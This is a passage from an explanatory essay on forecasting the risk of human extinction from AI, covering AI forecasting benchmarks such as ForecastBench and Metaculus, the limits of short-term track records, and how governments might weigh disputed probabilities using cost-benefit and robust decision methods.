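The groups also overlap more than their medians suggest. The middle half of the AI experts gave extinction chances from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of them were less worried than the median superforecaster. An official who decides to trust the experts still has to choose among estimates that differ by a factor of almost fifty.

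### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can build up long forecasting records quickly, so they might seem to offer a solution. The strongest ones combine several large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They search for news, break a question into smaller ones, make several forecasts and merge them. They can answer hundreds of questions in the time a person needs for a few. Some governments are already interested. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

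In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the strongest claim so far from an independent test. Half of the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, come from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A system from the company Cassi AI scored about as well as the superforecasters' median forecast overall, and slightly better on the market questions.

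The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were 0.14 to 0.16. These results do not show a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out. The institute says the comparison with humans becomes less reliable over time because superforecasters last took part in 2024.

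Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this comparison is unfair because the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and keep updating. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that because developers keep entering new systems, one may eventually pass the human score by chance. This may already have happened on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, where four Google DeepMind systems were ahead of the superforecasters in March 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, three of them had fallen behind by April as more questions resolved.

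Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test what the institute says they do. The institute values them because they often need judgement about "novel, one-off events". But its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A forecaster can base that forecast on hundreds of earlier matches, so it isn't a one-off event in the sense used here.

The systems may also have done well partly by following market prices, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), published under a pseudonym, reanalysed the forecasts of 527 entrants. Of these, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly did better after correction for the number of tests. On an index where always saying 50% scores about 50 points, copying the price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.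 Copying would therefore have achieved about four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead over always saying 50%.

The superforecasters also saw the prices, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But it does make parity easier to reach, because forecasters who start from the same good estimate will finish close together. The human score is also based on only 57 resolved market questions, which would make it hard to tell whether the best AI systems are slightly better or slightly worse than superforecasters.

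Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Its professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which remain hidden from the bots. It compares the median forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots, and picks those bots by their scores on other questions, so that a lucky run can't put a bot on the team and also count in the result. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains the method. For a yes-or-no question,

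**Bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)**

A negative average means that the professionals did better. The summer results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score | Probability bots gave to what happened, compared with professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
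| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then almost caught up with the professionals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so the result doesn't settle the argument over ForecastBench. But Good Judgment's July reply to the institute cited the professionals' large lead in all of Metaculus's competitions, and that lead has since almost disappeared.

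The best AI systems are probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In September 2026 AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecasting writer de Neufville (2026) withdrew his year-old view that AI couldn't compete with the best people, although he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

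### What thousands of resolved questions leave open

With 10,000 independent resolved questions, luck would hardly affect a forecaster's score. But if the questions all closed within months, the score would be a precise measure only of the forecaster's skill at short-term questions.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, a listener gives a record on such questions a weight of 5% when thinking about extinction from AI. Making the record a hundred times longer would improve the estimate that gets this weight, but the other 95% would still depend on what the listener believed without the record. A longer record could raise the weight only if it included questions more like extinction, such as those about decades-long changes or new technologies.

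Some evidence already suggests that AI systems' skill on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't automatically transfer to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Newer systems may do better, but a good record on ordinary questions didn't reveal the weakness.

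AI systems also rely on help that won't be available for forecasting extinction. They do much worse on ForecastBench without market prices, and no market can price extinction. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for the next three months, but when the question is about AI over the next 75 years, people disagree about whether the world will keep changing slowly.

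Asking many AI systems wouldn't help much either. Wilson reports a survey after the spring tournament in which the makers of the ten highest-ranked bots among those who replied all said they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version in their final forecasts. If ten such bots gave a 1% chance of extinction, they might all be repeating what one model had learned from published human estimates. Their agreement would then add nothing to that model's estimate, just as Goldman's disciples add nothing to their teacher's opinion. Adding weaker bots can even make the combined forecast worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

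AI forecasters could help with long horizons. Researchers can give a model only the information available before some past date and ask it to predict what happened next. If the model had learned only from text written before 1990, they could score its 25-year forecasts on thousands of questions in an afternoon. But today's best models learned from recent text and can't reliably ignore it, and a model trained only on older text would probably be weaker. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would cover only a past in which humanity survived.

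### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base drastic policies on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on companies releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The people who would lose from the ban could fairly ask why the risk is 3% and not 0.03%, and the government would have no past cases or accepted theory on which to base an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of AI milestones for less drastic measures.

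Defenders of forecasting reply that people who argue about policy already rely on estimates and should state them. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says people debating AI often assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. He compares extinction forecasts with surveys of expected inflation, which let economists track opinion over decades. Once people state their estimates, others can see where they disagree and hold them to those estimates.

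The demand for justification is reasonable, but it applies to inaction too. A government that lets companies build ever more powerful AI exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, in the belief that it is small enough. Reasonable people can reject that belief as well. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects similarly to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would increase it.

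Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many laws work that way, but for new medicines governments put the burden on the manufacturer, which must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Governments can require this because manufacturers can first test a medicine on a few thousand people. Nobody can run such a trial for extinction, so whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose. Who should bear the burden therefore depends mostly on which mistake would be worse, and a better forecast wouldn't settle that.

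The defenders are right that numbers make it easier to find disagreements and contradictions. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance that AI will help to shut down the US power grid, and says that if this happened, she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times her original estimate, so she has to change one of her numbers. If she had only said that the risk was "negligible" but that a big attack would worry her, nobody could have found the mistake.

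The argument about accountability is much stronger for near events. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%, and they raised it to 70% by 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February, and everyone could see who had been closer. Someone who gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 will never face that kind of test.

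A published number can also seem more authoritative than the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and praise the XPT for doing so. Karger agrees that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people they don't know. Both sides could therefore accept publishing probabilities with the reasons for them, but they would still disagree about whether those reasons justify an expensive law.

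### One measure that unites the forecasters and one that divides them

Whether a disagreement about probability matters depends on the decision. In a simple cost-benefit calculation, a measure is worth taking if the risk is above

**Threshold = cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × loss if the catastrophe happens)**

Suppose a government values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion and is considering a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, the threshold is 10 billion / (0.1 × 100 trillion) = 0.1%. If it costs $100 billion, the threshold is 1%. (All these figures are illustrative.)

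| Cost of measure | Threshold | Benefit if the risk is 0.4% | Benefit if the risk is 3% | Forecasters' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $40 billion | $300 billion | Both say yes |
| $100 billion | 1% | $40 billion | $300 billion | They disagree |
| $500 billion | 5% | $40 billion | $300 billion | Both say no |

A superforecaster who estimates the probability at about 0.4% and an AI expert who estimates it at 3% should agree about both the $10 billion measure and the $500 billion one. The government needs to choose between their estimates only for measures with thresholds between 0.4% and 3%.

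For the $100 billion measure, the government could take a weighted average of the two estimates. If w is the weight on the expert, the average is 3% × w + 0.4% × (1 − w), which passes 1% when w is about 0.23. The government should therefore take the measure if it thinks the expert deserves at least a quarter of the weight, even if it doesn't think the expert is more likely to be right.

The other numbers in the formula can matter more than the probability. If the $10 billion measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, its threshold would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the forecasters would disagree about whether it was worthwhile. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development increases the risk, no probability of catastrophe would justify restricting it for safety. The value placed on the loss can have an even bigger effect. Some people count all the future lives that extinction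 would prevent. If counting them raises the loss a millionfold, the threshold falls from 0.1% to one in a billion, and almost any measure seems worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

The calculation must also use the risk as it would be without the government's measure. Another reader of their essay points out that this risk is hard to define for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable. Some XPT participants gave low estimates partly because they expected governments to step in, so a government would be misusing those estimates if it took them as a reason not to act.

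### Decisions that don't depend on one number

With robust decision methods, people can choose measures that turn out acceptably across a range of estimates, without agreeing on which estimate is best. The simplest method is to take only the measures that every estimate in the range supports. For estimates between 0.4% and 3%, that means taking the $10 billion measure.

Another method, minimax regret, is to work out the most each choice could lose compared with the best alternative, then pick the choice with the smallest such loss. If the government takes the $100 billion measure and the risk is really 0.4%, it spends $60 billion more than the measure is worth. If it refuses and the risk is 3%, it gives up a net benefit of $200 billion. By this method the government would take the measure, even though the forecasters disagree about the risk.

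Governments can also look for measures with other benefits. Suppose the $100 billion measure improved computer security and prevented $95 billion of ordinary crime. Its net cost would be $5 billion and its threshold would fall to 0.05%, so both forecasters could support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which make sense across many estimates of the risk and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways adds that such policies should also help on balance if the risk is high. A policy could easily help in the first case but not the second, for example by improving security a little while leaving the main danger untouched.

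Even with robust methods, someone has to decide which estimates belong in the range. If the range includes a forecaster who says one in a million, the $10 billion measure has an expected benefit of only $10 million on that estimate, so the measure no longer has everyone's support. If the highest estimate is 1.2% instead of 3%, refusing the $100 billion measure gives up at most $20 billion, and refusing is the minimax regret choice. The government then has to judge whether the forecasters who say 3% are credible enough to include, which is much the same judgement it hoped to avoid.

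These methods also can't make every decision uncontroversial. Halting the development of advanced AI would cost a great deal and do little good if the danger were tiny, so only people with fairly high estimates of the danger would support it. A government could wait for more evidence, which is sensible if the evidence is likely to arrive while it can still act. But turning down the $100 billion measure because forecasters disagree isn't neutral, since that is what the 0.4% forecaster recommended.
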